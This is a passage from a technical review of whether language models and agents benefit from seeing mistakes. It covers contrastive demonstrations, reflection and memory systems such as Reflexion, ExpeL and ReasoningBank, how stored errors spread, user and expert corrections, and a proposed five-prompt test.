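The benefits are less well understood than the harm, and none of these studies examined a model's internals while it processed contrastive demonstrations. The usual explanation is that the contrast isolates the feature that makes an answer wrong, but the prompt may also help by making the expected format clearer or simply by containing more worked text. The table shows how to distinguish these explanations.

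| Source of the benefit | Replace the wrong solution with a second correct one | Swap the labels "correct" and "wrong" | Make the two solutions differ in only one step | State the format clearly in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Benefit shrinks | Accuracy falls | Benefit grows | Benefit remains |
| Clearer format | Benefit remains | Little change | Little change | Benefit mostly disappears |
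| More worked text | Benefit remains | Little change | Little change | Benefit remains |

Existing results cover parts of this table and support different explanations. Alazraki and colleagues tested a second correct solution on one model, and the result supports the contrast explanation. Their longer prompts with only correct examples support the length explanation for easy arithmetic. Chia and colleagues found that nonsensical errors also worked, which counts against contrast. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce that study's gains when they used better answer extraction, which supports the format explanation.

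Swapping the labels would be the most informative test, because it changes neither the length nor the format of the prompt. Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test by reversing the scores on earlier programs, and the model did only slightly worse. But those programs were attempts at the same problem, so a good one can help whatever its score. When the demonstrations are about other questions, a model that learned from the contrast between right and wrong answers should do clearly worse with the labels swapped.

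## Do agents learn from a written record of their failures?

An agent has more chances to learn from mistakes than a model answering a single question, because it acts in several steps and sees the result of each. It clicks a link or runs a command, and the environment (perhaps a website, a set of programs or a simulated house) returns a new page or an error message. Often the whole attempt is also judged a success or failure. The software around the agent can then record the failure in different forms.

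*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to find the date of a customer's first purchase from an online shop. It looked only at a table of recent orders and reported the latest one. A raw record of this failure would contain every page and click. A reflection on this task would explain that the table left out older orders, so the next attempt should open the full order history. A stored lesson would leave out the shop and the customer, and advise checking that a list is complete before picking its first or last entry.

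A raw record contains the failed actions, which a model can copy. A reflection or lesson can leave them out, but it is useful only if its writer diagnosed the failure correctly.

### Trying the same task again

An early and influential method of this kind is Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built as a loop.

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a comparison with the right answer, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another language model.
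3. If the attempt failed, a language model reads it and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The agent starts the task again with its latest reflections in the prompt, usually no more than three.

One test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. The evaluator rejected an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With written reflections on its failures, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. A baseline agent that retried with no memory of its failures stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished about 22 percentage points behind.

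This comparison shows that some record of the failure helps, but not that a reflection is the best kind. A second test, on HotpotQA questions, compared a version of the agent that had its most recent failed attempt in the context with one that also had a reflection. The reflection raised accuracy by 8 points. Software checked each answer against the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. An agent would often lack this help in practice.

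### Lessons for other tasks

A reflection specific to one task, such as a note about a spatula, is of little use when the next task is to cool a tomato. *ExpeL* (2023) describes an agent that attempts a set of training tasks, extracts general insights from its experience and uses them on new tasks, without changing the model's weights. This is much like LEAP, which draws principles from wrong answers to questions, but ExpeL's lessons come from sequences of actions.

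How well this works depends heavily on the model. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested ExpeL on ALFWorld. ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

### How ReasoningBank stores successes and failures

In ReasoningBank, the agent starts with an empty memory and works through a stream of tasks, with no separate training phase or access to correct answers. After each task, the model that controls the agent also judges whether the attempt succeeded. It then writes up to three memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. The model is prompted to explain why the approach worked after a success, or to identify the cause and a way to prevent it after a failure. The advice shouldn't be tied to a particular website or request.

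When a new task arrives, software finds the most similar earlier task and adds its items to the agent's instructions. At each step, the agent must state whether it will use each item. New items are added to the collection, and old ones are never removed.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of shopping, administration, programming and forum websites. The overall success rate rose for three models that newer ones have since replaced: Gemini 2.5 Flash (40.5% to 48.8%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (46.7% to 53.9%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (41.7% to 46.3%).

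To find out what the failures contributed, the researchers compared memory built from successes alone with memory built from both successes and failures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shopping tasks. They did the same for two other methods, which normally store only successes. Synapse puts past attempts in the prompt as examples, and AWM extracts routines from them. Without any memory, the agent succeeded on 39.0% of the tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

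| Memory format | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Past attempts (Synapse) | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| Routines (AWM) | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 46.5 | 49.7 |

Only ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, gained much from failures, while Synapse and AWM present whatever they store as something to imitate. One would expect this result if a failure needs interpretation before it is useful. But the differences are small. With failures added, ReasoningBank solved six more tasks, Synapse solved two more and AWM solved four fewer. Successes alone accounted for 7.5 of the 10.7 points ReasoningBank gained over having no memory.

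The extra 3.2 points may come from having more tasks in memory rather than from anything special about failures. When the agent learns only from successes, many tasks leave nothing in memory, so the most similar stored task may not be very similar. Adding failures fills these gaps. Because the agent retrieves items from just one earlier task, a lesson from a failure replaces a lesson from a success rather than adding to it. A control with the same number of attempts in memory, all successful, would show whether failures themselves help or only make a close match more likely.

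Retrieving more wasn't better. The success rate fell from 49.7% with items from one earlier task to 46.0% with two and 44.4% with four.

The model also judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time, so some attempts recorded as failures were successes, and vice versa. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of different quality and found similar success rates when between 70% and 90% of verdicts were right, though perfect verdicts gave the best results. This suggests that much of a lesson's value doesn't depend on whether the attempt behind it really failed.

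In another experiment, the agent attempted each task five times, and the model compared the attempts before writing lessons. When a model then chose the best of the five, the success rate was 55.1%, compared with 52.4% when the lessons came from each attempt separately. This method resembles a contrastive demonstration, except that the model sees the contrast when it writes the lesson, not when it uses it.

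### When stored errors spread

ReasoningBank turns past failures into advice for the agent. Other agents store each task with their own output, right or wrong, and later retrieve both as demonstrations. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects agents over hundreds or thousands of tasks. Of their three agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini, one wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path of a car, and one identified attacks in network traffic.

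The study compared four rules for adding to memory. An agent started with 100 or 180 examples and added nothing, every attempt, the attempts that a language model approved, or only the attempts that matched the correct answer closely enough. The table gives the success rate in percent.

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
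| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents performed worse when they added every output to memory than when they added none, and the difference was clear for two of them. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience following", their term for the finding that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. A wrong output therefore leads to another, which also enters the memory and can mislead the agent again.

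To check whether the errors were responsible, they repeated the driving test with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's outputs in them with correct ones. The agent performed better with the corrected examples. When it stored everything, or only what a language model approved, the gap widened as it completed more tasks.

A memory can be useful even when much of it is wrong. In the hospital test, the language model approved about 1,780 attempts for storage, but the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so more than half of the stored attempts must have been errors. Accuracy was still almost twice as high as with the initial examples alone. When the agent stored every attempt, well over 80% of those added were errors, and accuracy fell.

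These results are a good argument for storing only successes if the memory holds raw, unlabelled attempts. They don't show that failures are useless, because no version marked the wrong outputs as wrong. Storing only correct attempts also requires knowing which ones are correct, and the experiments used the answer key for this.

Successful experience can mislead an agent too. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot that performs physical tasks using stored instructions. The robot failed in 93 of 510 test episodes, and in 41 of those failures it closely reused coordinates from memory. When tightening a nut, it reused coordinates heavily in all 14 successes and all six failures, so reusing them usually helped but also caused the errors.

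### Raw records or distilled lessons?

Wang and colleagues, who ran the test of ExpeL above, found in a broader comparison that agents did better with a memory of past attempts than with a memory of lessons. They tested three recent models on ALFWorld, a simulated online shop and a set of simulated science experiments, giving each agent ten rounds of practice before new tasks. The average success rate over the nine combinations of model and environment was 53.5% when memory contained past attempts, 49.0% when it contained lessons and 49.3% when it contained both. The results from Reflexion and ReasoningBank instead suggest that storing lessons is safer than storing attempts, as would be expected if models imitate what they retrieve.

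They suggest that lessons spread errors that are hard to reverse, which they call "error reproduction". A faulty rule influences the agent's next attempts, and the new rules the model draws from those attempts can contain the same fault, even after someone deletes the original rule. Their evidence is mostly a statistical association between earlier and later rules, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

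The alternative method keeps only the attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, the model either uses similar attempts directly or writes fresh guidance from them, which the software discards afterwards. This method reached 59.9%. Storing the guidance for later use lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Lessons therefore worked better when the model wrote them for the task at hand than when it reused old ones.

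The method can produce three kinds of guidance. High-level plans and reusable action patterns draw on successes, while the third kind analyses failures, with a success for comparison if one is available. Across the nine combinations, the agent chose the third kind for 14% to 29% of tasks. When the researchers restricted Qwen3-Coder-Next to a single kind, it did best with high-level plans on ALFWorld and with reusable action patterns in the online shop. The failure analyses were apparently worth consulting some of the time, but not as the only source of guidance.

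*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) compares successes and failures more directly, on a task where the agent must handle questions that have no answer. When memory consisted of shortened records of past attempts, both models did best with successes alone. When it consisted of principles, one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, did best with failures alone. A third format, called insights, gave similar results with successes alone and failures alone. This pattern fits the ReasoningBank comparison, since a record of a failure has to be turned into advice before it shows the agent what to do, as a record of a success already does.

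### How much do failures add to successes?

Other studies from 2026 have removed one kind of experience at a time. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B completed 61.2% of ALFWorld tasks without memory and 96.3% with a memory of successes and corrected failures. Removing the failures lowered the success rate to 86.8%, and removing the successes lowered it to 83.8%. The system also tests each memory before accepting it. Removing those tests lowered the rate to 73.4%, a larger drop than removing either kind of memory.

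*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that, on two sets of tasks, agents did better with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone, and best with the two combined. But lessons from failures alone also had the highest regression rates (9.3% and 9.4%), a measure of the harm done by memory. To address this, the paper proposes storing each lesson with the evidence it came from, so that the agent can check the lesson before relying on it.

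In other papers, the differences are smaller or less certain. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) reports 51.6% on HotpotQA with failures alone and 50.8% with successes alone, a gap within the margin of error. In *MAGE* (2026), a stronger teacher writes corrections for a model's mistakes. Removing the model's own successes from memory lowered its average on GSM8K from 88.2% to 80.4%, but the second score varied widely between runs. *Learning from Failures* (2026) reports that small models using tools did worse on both of its tests when the memory contained only successes.

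One example in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) suggests how lessons from failures and lessons from successes might complement each other. A task required ten pieces of evidence on several topics. Without memory, the agent made a single generic search and chose tools that covered only 20% of what it needed. With lessons from failures, it split the request into five searches and covered 80%, but took ten turns. With lessons from successes, it reached the same coverage in five turns. This is a single case, and in it the lessons from successes alone were clearly more efficient.

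These results suggest that agents usually do better with memories of both failures and successes than with memories of successes alone. But most of the results come from papers that present a system designed to use both, and removing either kind also leaves the agent with fewer memories.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

The failures discussed so far came from finished attempts, but an agent in the middle of a task usually has the failed action in its context. Gumaan measured how much more likely this makes small models to repeat the action. Among four possible tool calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the context included the call and its error message. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the attempt.

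To separate copying from the meaning of the error message, Gumaan also tested a neutral message that acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The change in the call's log-probability then splits into two parts:

log *p*(after failure) − log *p*(before) = [log *p*(after neutral message) − log *p*(before)] + [log *p*(after failure) − log *p*(after neutral message)].

The first bracket measures the effect of having the call in the context, and the second measures the effect of learning that it failed. The first accounted for 83% of the increase, while the second was small. The error message slightly reduced repetition in program repair but slightly increased it in tool calling, perhaps because the message repeats the tool's name and arguments.

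Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect and eliminated exact repeats, which is another reason to prefer a description to a raw record. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt and trying again worked worst, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats, because the same context leads the model to write the same call. These models were all small, so the models that now run most agents may differ in how much they copy the record and how much they respond to its meaning.

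### Cleaning the record

Deleting a failure from the record also doesn't undo its effects. If an agent has booked the wrong restaurant, removing the booking from its history doesn't cancel it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied the record and the environment separately. Earlier work on error histories, such as Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiments, had no environment whose state could differ from the record.

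In the researchers' first experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. They saved 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the wrong value in place, edited the history and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong slots that ended up correct.

| What the history contains | Correct (%) |
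|---|---|
| The original error | 50.1 |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 50.6 |
| The error and a note that identifies it and gives the right value | 65.8 |
| A false record that the agent entered the right value | 43.7 |

The model did worse with the cleaned history than with the original, even though the cleaned one contained the right value and no longer showed the wrong one. Copying can't explain this, because a model that copied the value from its history would have corrected the slot. More plausibly, the model treated the slot as finished. This doesn't account for the nearly two thirds of the loss that came from other slots, for which Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation.

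The note helped mainly because it supplied the answer. In a follow-up, the correct value alone gave most of the benefit, while a note that identified the error without correcting it had no clear effect. The comparison with the cleaned history isn't entirely fair, because the note came from the user, while the false record appeared as the agent's own action. Models may give more weight to a user's message.

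The second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After an agent changed some data, the researchers either kept or reversed the change and, independently, made the record show success or failure. The table gives the percentage of tasks the same two models completed.

| | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28.5 | 45.4 |
| The change is present | 48.8 | 38.5 |

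The models did better when the record matched the environment, and this effect was clear in six of the eight. After a false report of failure, they sometimes made the change again. In tasks where the original action had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added a duplicate in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. So a report of failure influences larger models, unlike the small ones in Gumaan's study, which Pakhomov and colleagues cite as the closest to theirs. The size of the effect may be partly due to the wording, since the failure message also included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message was just the app's ordinary confirmation.

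## Which mistakes and whose critiques should go into the prompt?

Most of the critiques and lessons discussed so far came from language models. Users also correct models, and they know what they wanted, which a model can't work out by comparing two answers. Anyone who builds a prompt from mistakes has to choose between these sources, decide which mistakes to use, and decide whether to show those mistakes to the model at all.

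### Corrections from users

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) is an early system for reusing corrections. In its main example, a user asks GPT-3 for a word similar to "good". The model takes this to mean a word that sounds similar and answers "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning". When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", software adds this explanation to the question, and the model answers "amazed".

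The procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers a question and also states how it understood the question, because the demonstrations in its prompt do the same.
2. If the stated understanding is wrong, the user corrects it. The software stores the question and the correction, but not the wrong answer.
3. When a new question arrives, the software looks for the most similar stored question and retrieves its correction, provided the match is close enough.
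4. The model answers the new question with the correction attached. Some demonstrations in the prompt show how to use one.

A user can correct the model without knowing the right answer, as long as they know what the question meant. These corrections are therefore easier to collect than the corrected solutions in a contrastive demonstration.

On questions about relationships between words, GPT-3 understood the request 37% of the time without the memory and 98% with it. It understood 80% of the time when the prompt instead contained as many recent corrections as would fit, relevant or not. On a second task, unscrambling words, the unselective prompt did as well as the selective one (91% and 90%, compared with 77% without corrections), but it was about three times as expensive.

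Finding the right correction was harder when similar cases had few words in common. In one task, the model had to identify the moral issue in a situation and judge it. Falsifying a time sheet and lying to one's parents about studying both involve lying to an authority, but a search for similar wording won't connect them. Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict the correction a new situation would need, then searched for a stored correction like it. The score rose from 34.4 without memory to 38.5 with an ordinary search and 45.2 with the trained model, so most of the gain came from the better search. Even then, poor retrieval contributed to about a third of the misunderstandings they examined.

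Later systems also try to match mistakes by what went wrong. *Memo-SQL* (2026), which helps a model write database queries, compares the model's new draft with past faulty queries and retrieves the most similar ones with their corrections. *Explanation based In-Context Demonstrations Retrieval for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) compares explanations of errors instead of the sentences that contain them, because very different sentences can contain the same grammatical error.

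A model can also apply a correction too widely. In an example from *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a model has to find people aged at least 18 but writes a query for ages above 18, which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The correction is to include the boundary, but applying it to a request for people above 18 would introduce an error. *COUNTERMEM* stores the conditions for using each correction, and its software can select none. *MindMemOS* (2026) doesn't store corrections that matter only to the current task.

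The MemPrompt experiments simulated users with software that took its corrections from the datasets' annotations, so the corrections were always sincere and nearly always right. Real users make mistakes, and a stored mistake can do lasting harm. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies agents that save users' claims in their notes and then fail at later tasks because of them. Two turns of explicitly editing the notes lowered the failure rate from 35.3% to 29.9% for one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% for another. Taking the claim back in conversation worked less well.

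### Corrections from experts and from software

Databricks' *MemAlign*, the closest recent counterpart to MemPrompt, is for models that grade other models' work. Companies use these "judges" to check their products' output, but a judge's standards may differ from those of the company's experts. In one of the paper's examples, a customer complains of being charged twice, and a support bot correctly explains that one charge will be reversed. The judge approves the reply, but the expert finds it too cold and wants it to begin with reassurance.

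MemAlign uses the expert's written comments in two ways. A model turns them into general principles, like those in LEAP, which are always in the judge's prompt. Software also stores cases that the judge got wrong and adds those most similar to the new case to the prompt as demonstrations.

Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, tested whether the demonstrations were necessary. Experts had graded 50 machine-learning notebooks (documents that combine code and notes) on nine aspects, mostly on a scale from 1 to 3. For the handling of missing data, the judge's scores originally differed from the experts' by an average of 0.47 points. Adding principles and retrieved notebooks reduced the difference to 0.05, but adding principles alone didn't reduce it. On another aspect, principles alone raised the average difference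 from 0.06 to 0.40.

The researchers had expected the opposite, since 50 notebooks seemed too few to include close matches for a new one. Their result is a reason not to replace every example with a rule. It doesn't contradict the LEAP experiments, which kept the correct demonstrations in the prompt. But the figures come from a small sample, and the company was testing its own product. The researchers also appear to have estimated the uncertainty by drawing samples of 100 from the 50 notebooks, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

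Experts' comments are useful only if the experts agree. On the aspect where the notebook graders disagreed most, the full system didn't improve the judge and may have made it slightly worse. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* advises users to consult several experts, ask for clear reasons and include at least 30% poor or fair examples. The 30% minimum is a sensible precaution, because a model can also learn from its demonstrations how often to expect an error.

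On one dataset, Databricks found that written comments worked slightly better than scores alone with five or fewer examples, and that the gap narrowed as examples were added. Critiques may look more useful here than in the mathematics experiments of Alazraki and colleagues because a few scores don't show that a company wants its replies to begin with reassurance. With enough scored replies, the model may be able to infer the rule.

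Where people can't supply critiques, a model can write them from labelled data, as Hassell, Zhang and colleagues do in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*. For some tasks, software can identify the error exactly. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses a program that finds the first invalid step in a plan and turns it into a note for the prompt. With notes from 60 training problems, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on the paper's two measures of plan quality rose from 26 to 63 and from 19 to 59 in one version of the task, and from 4 to 55 and from 0 to 53 in another. Such notes avoid the mistakes found in GPT-4's critiques. They may also contain rules of the task that the model didn't know. If so, a list of those rules might have helped as much.

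### Showing a style to avoid

Contrastive demonstrations serve a different purpose in matters of taste. If a reader likes a reply that is short, friendly and full of examples, that reply alone doesn't show which of these qualities the reader cares about. Adding a reply the reader likes less can narrow this down.

Gao and Das (2024), in *Customizing Language Model Responses with Contrastive In-Context Learning*, tested this with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They took questions from a cooking forum and from a section of Reddit where people can ask anything, and used the highest-rated answer to each as the positive example. The negative example was either the lowest-rated human answer or the model's own answer to the same question, written without any examples. They compared four kinds of prompt:

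- one or two questions with good answers only;
- one question with a good and a less good answer, labelled as such;
- the model's own analysis of how the two answers differ, without the answers;
- both the pair and the analysis.

The human-written and model-generated negatives worked about equally well. GPT-4 scored the results between 0 and 1, and the scores for the two kinds of negative never differed by more than 0.011 on either forum with any model. The generated ones did slightly better in all nine comparisons on Reddit, while the human ones did slightly better in seven of nine on the cooking forum. Gao and Das suggest that Reddit users often reject answers for being rude or self-promotional, which these models' answers seldom are, whereas a model's own answer shows the faults it tends to have, such as a lack of emotion or detail. The same argument favours a model's genuine errors over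 shuffled ones. Generated negatives also take less work, since the user needs to supply only good answers.

The size of the overall benefit is less certain, because the GPT-4 judge saw positive and negative examples in its own prompt and might favor a model that had learned from similar pairs. On Reddit, the judge scored GPT-4's answers at 0.590 with two good examples and 0.665 to 0.670 with a pair and an analysis. A separate program, trained to predict Reddit votes, scored them at 0.656 and 0.660 to 0.665. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the second result is much weaker evidence of a benefit.

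One of the tasks, writing sentences containing five given words, had an objective score. The negative examples were the model's own failures. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Model | Two good examples | One pair | Analysis only | Pair and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 77.2 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| ChatGPT | 81.0 | 86.6 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4 | 90.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 94.3 |

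All three models did best with both the pair and the analysis, and better with the pair alone than with the analysis alone. Gao and Das think the analysis generalises better but can be vague, while the examples are more specific. The notebook experiment also suggests this. However, Gao and Das didn't ask the models to analyse good examples alone, so some of the benefit may come from thinking about the task before answering.

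Pairs didn't always help. In another test, ChatGPT had written a concise and a detailed answer to each cooking question, and the models had to follow one of these styles. GPT-3's answers had an average similarity of 0.887 to the preferred version after one good example, but 0.817 after a pair containing both styles, which was lower than the 0.849 it scored with no examples. The unwanted style may have influenced the model despite its label. But GPT-4 did better with the pair than with good examples alone, and better still after writing an analysis.

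### Using mistakes to choose correct examples

Mistakes can also guide the choice of correct examples without appearing in the prompt. Liang and colleagues have GPT-3.5-Turbo attempt half the questions in a dataset, and software sorts the questions by whether the model answered correctly. For each new question, the software finds a similar one that the model got wrong. It then finds a question resembling the failed one that the model got right, and adds the model's solution to the prompt.

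Suppose the new question is about the calories in a box of cookies, and the model previously failed a question about the cost of a crate of bottles. The software might choose a correct solution about the weight of a crate of apples. Liang and colleagues compare this to a student practising more problems of the kind they tend to get wrong.

They tested two versions, each with two correct demonstrations. One combines a solution found through a mistake with an ordinary similar one, and the other uses two found through mistakes. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last task, the model joins the final letters of several words.

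| Dataset | Two random | Two similar | One similar, one through a mistake | Two through mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 85.5 | 83.0 | 87.6 | 83.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 73.1 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| SingleEq | 94.1 | 92.1 | 94.8 | 94.1 |
| SVAMP | 81.8 | 81.8 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 75.6 | 75.2 | 75.9 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Last letters | 76.0 | 67.7 | 76.5 | 83.3 |

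Liang and colleagues' claim that their method beat every alternative on all seven datasets holds only if one picks the better of its two versions for each dataset after seeing the results. Compared with using two random correct solutions, the mixed version gained 0.8 points on average. The other version gained 1.3, nearly all of it from the last-letters task.

Random solutions also did at least as well as similar ones on every dataset, which suggests another reason why the method might work. A solution found through a failed question is one step further from the new question than its nearest match. When the nearest matches are poor demonstrations, this added distance could help even if the failure itself doesn't matter. One could test this by finding solutions in the same way through questions that the model had answered correctly.

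A second experiment varied how many of six demonstrations came from mistakes, but the results don't show which number is best. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 80.0% when all six came from mistakes, 75.2% when five did and 78.3% when none did. This erratic pattern suggests that differences of a few points are partly due to chance. The method's clearest advantage is that its prompts contain no errors for the model to copy.

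### Correct examples can mislead too

A prompt can still cause problems when it contains no mistakes. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 sentences from film reviews, each correctly labelled positive or negative. They edited some of the sentences to reverse their meaning and updated the labels. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became a negative example when they changed "can" to "can't". The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary sentences.

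| Model | No demonstrations | None edited | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

When every example was edited, the three small models did much worse than with no examples, even though every label was correct. The edited sentences tend to pair favourable words with a negative label, and Qiu and colleagues argue that the models applied this pattern to ordinary sentences. Losing the useful examples doesn't explain the whole drop, because Llama-2 7B still scored 85.6% when they replaced all the sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east".

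Ordinary examples can do the same kind of harm. When the test sentences were edited too, Llama-2 7B scored 93.6% without examples, 48.0% with ordinary ones and 88.7% with edited ones. The harm depended on whether the examples resembled the questions the model had to answer.

The problem is much smaller in large recent models. Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B lost less than a point on ordinary sentences. On the hardest set of logic problems, the researchers added distracting facts to the demonstrations and reordered the rest. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, but Qwen3.5 27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. Editing half the film reviews did little damage even among the small models, so a varied set of examples offers some protection. As another safeguard, *You Only Edit Once* (2026) has a model inspect the demonstrations chosen for each question and delete or replace one if necessary.

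### A test with five prompts

Since results vary so much between models and tasks, anyone planning to use mistakes in a prompt should test them on their own questions. Five prompts are enough to separate the main possibilities:

- **Positive-only:** eight questions with correct answers.
- **Length-matched positive-only:** the same eight and enough further correct examples to equal the longest prompt in the test.
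- **Contrastive:** the original eight, each with a labelled wrong answer before the correct one.
- **Contrastive with critique:** the same, with an explanation of each mistake.
- **Principles alone:** the original eight correct examples and rules drawn from the mistakes, but none of the mistakes themselves.

The mistakes should come from the model being tested, and a person should check the critiques and principles. The test questions must be new but otherwise like the ones the model will face in use. Adding a run with no demonstrations takes little extra work and would reveal the problem Qiu and colleagues describe.

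The test should measure both accuracy and how often the model makes the error shown in the prompt, because accuracy alone can hide an important change. Suppose the error is taking a fraction of the original amount instead of the remainder, as in the problem about Bill's donuts. Of 400 test questions, 100 allow this error. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Accuracy | Shown error | Other errors |
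|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 300 | 75% | 8 | 92 |
| Length-matched positive-only | 308 | 77% | 8 | 84 |
| Contrastive | 320 | 80% | 18 | 62 |
| Contrastive with critique | 316 | 79% | 12 | 72 |
| Principles alone | 312 | 78% | 5 | 83 |

The contrastive prompt has the highest accuracy, five points above the positive-only prompt, although the extra correct examples alone account for two of those points. But the error shown in the prompt more than doubles, from 8 cases to 18. Accuracy still rises because the model makes 30 fewer errors of other kinds. A user who looked only at accuracy would choose the prompt that produces this mistake most often.

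The increase should be measured against the 100 questions that allow the error, which gives 8% and 18%. Nam and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers that match the shown error, which is a useful supplement but can mislead on its own. With the length-matched prompt, this share rises from 8.0% to 8.7% because the model makes fewer errors of other kinds, even though it makes the shown error exactly as often.

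The column of other errors also matters because a prompt can fix one fault and introduce another. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tells its human raters to fail a revision that resolves the user's complaint but badly damages another part of the answer.

Every prompt is tested on the same questions, so the user can check whether a difference between two prompts is likely to be chance by looking only at the questions where just one of them leads to the shown error. Suppose the contrastive prompt alone leads to the error on 13 questions and the positive-only prompt alone does on 3, which gives the net increase of 10. If the two prompts were equally prone to the error, each of these 16 questions would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur about 2% of the time. But five prompts allow ten such comparisons, so the user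 should decide in advance which ones matter. They should also repeat the test with a different set of mistakes, since one badly chosen example could have caused the result.

The best prompt then depends on how serious each error is. If every other error counts as 1 and the shown error counts as *c*, the total is 62 + 18*c* for the contrastive prompt and 83 + 5*c* for principles alone. The two are equal when *c* is 21/13, or about 1.6. When *c* is higher, the prompt with principles alone is better, despite its lower accuracy.
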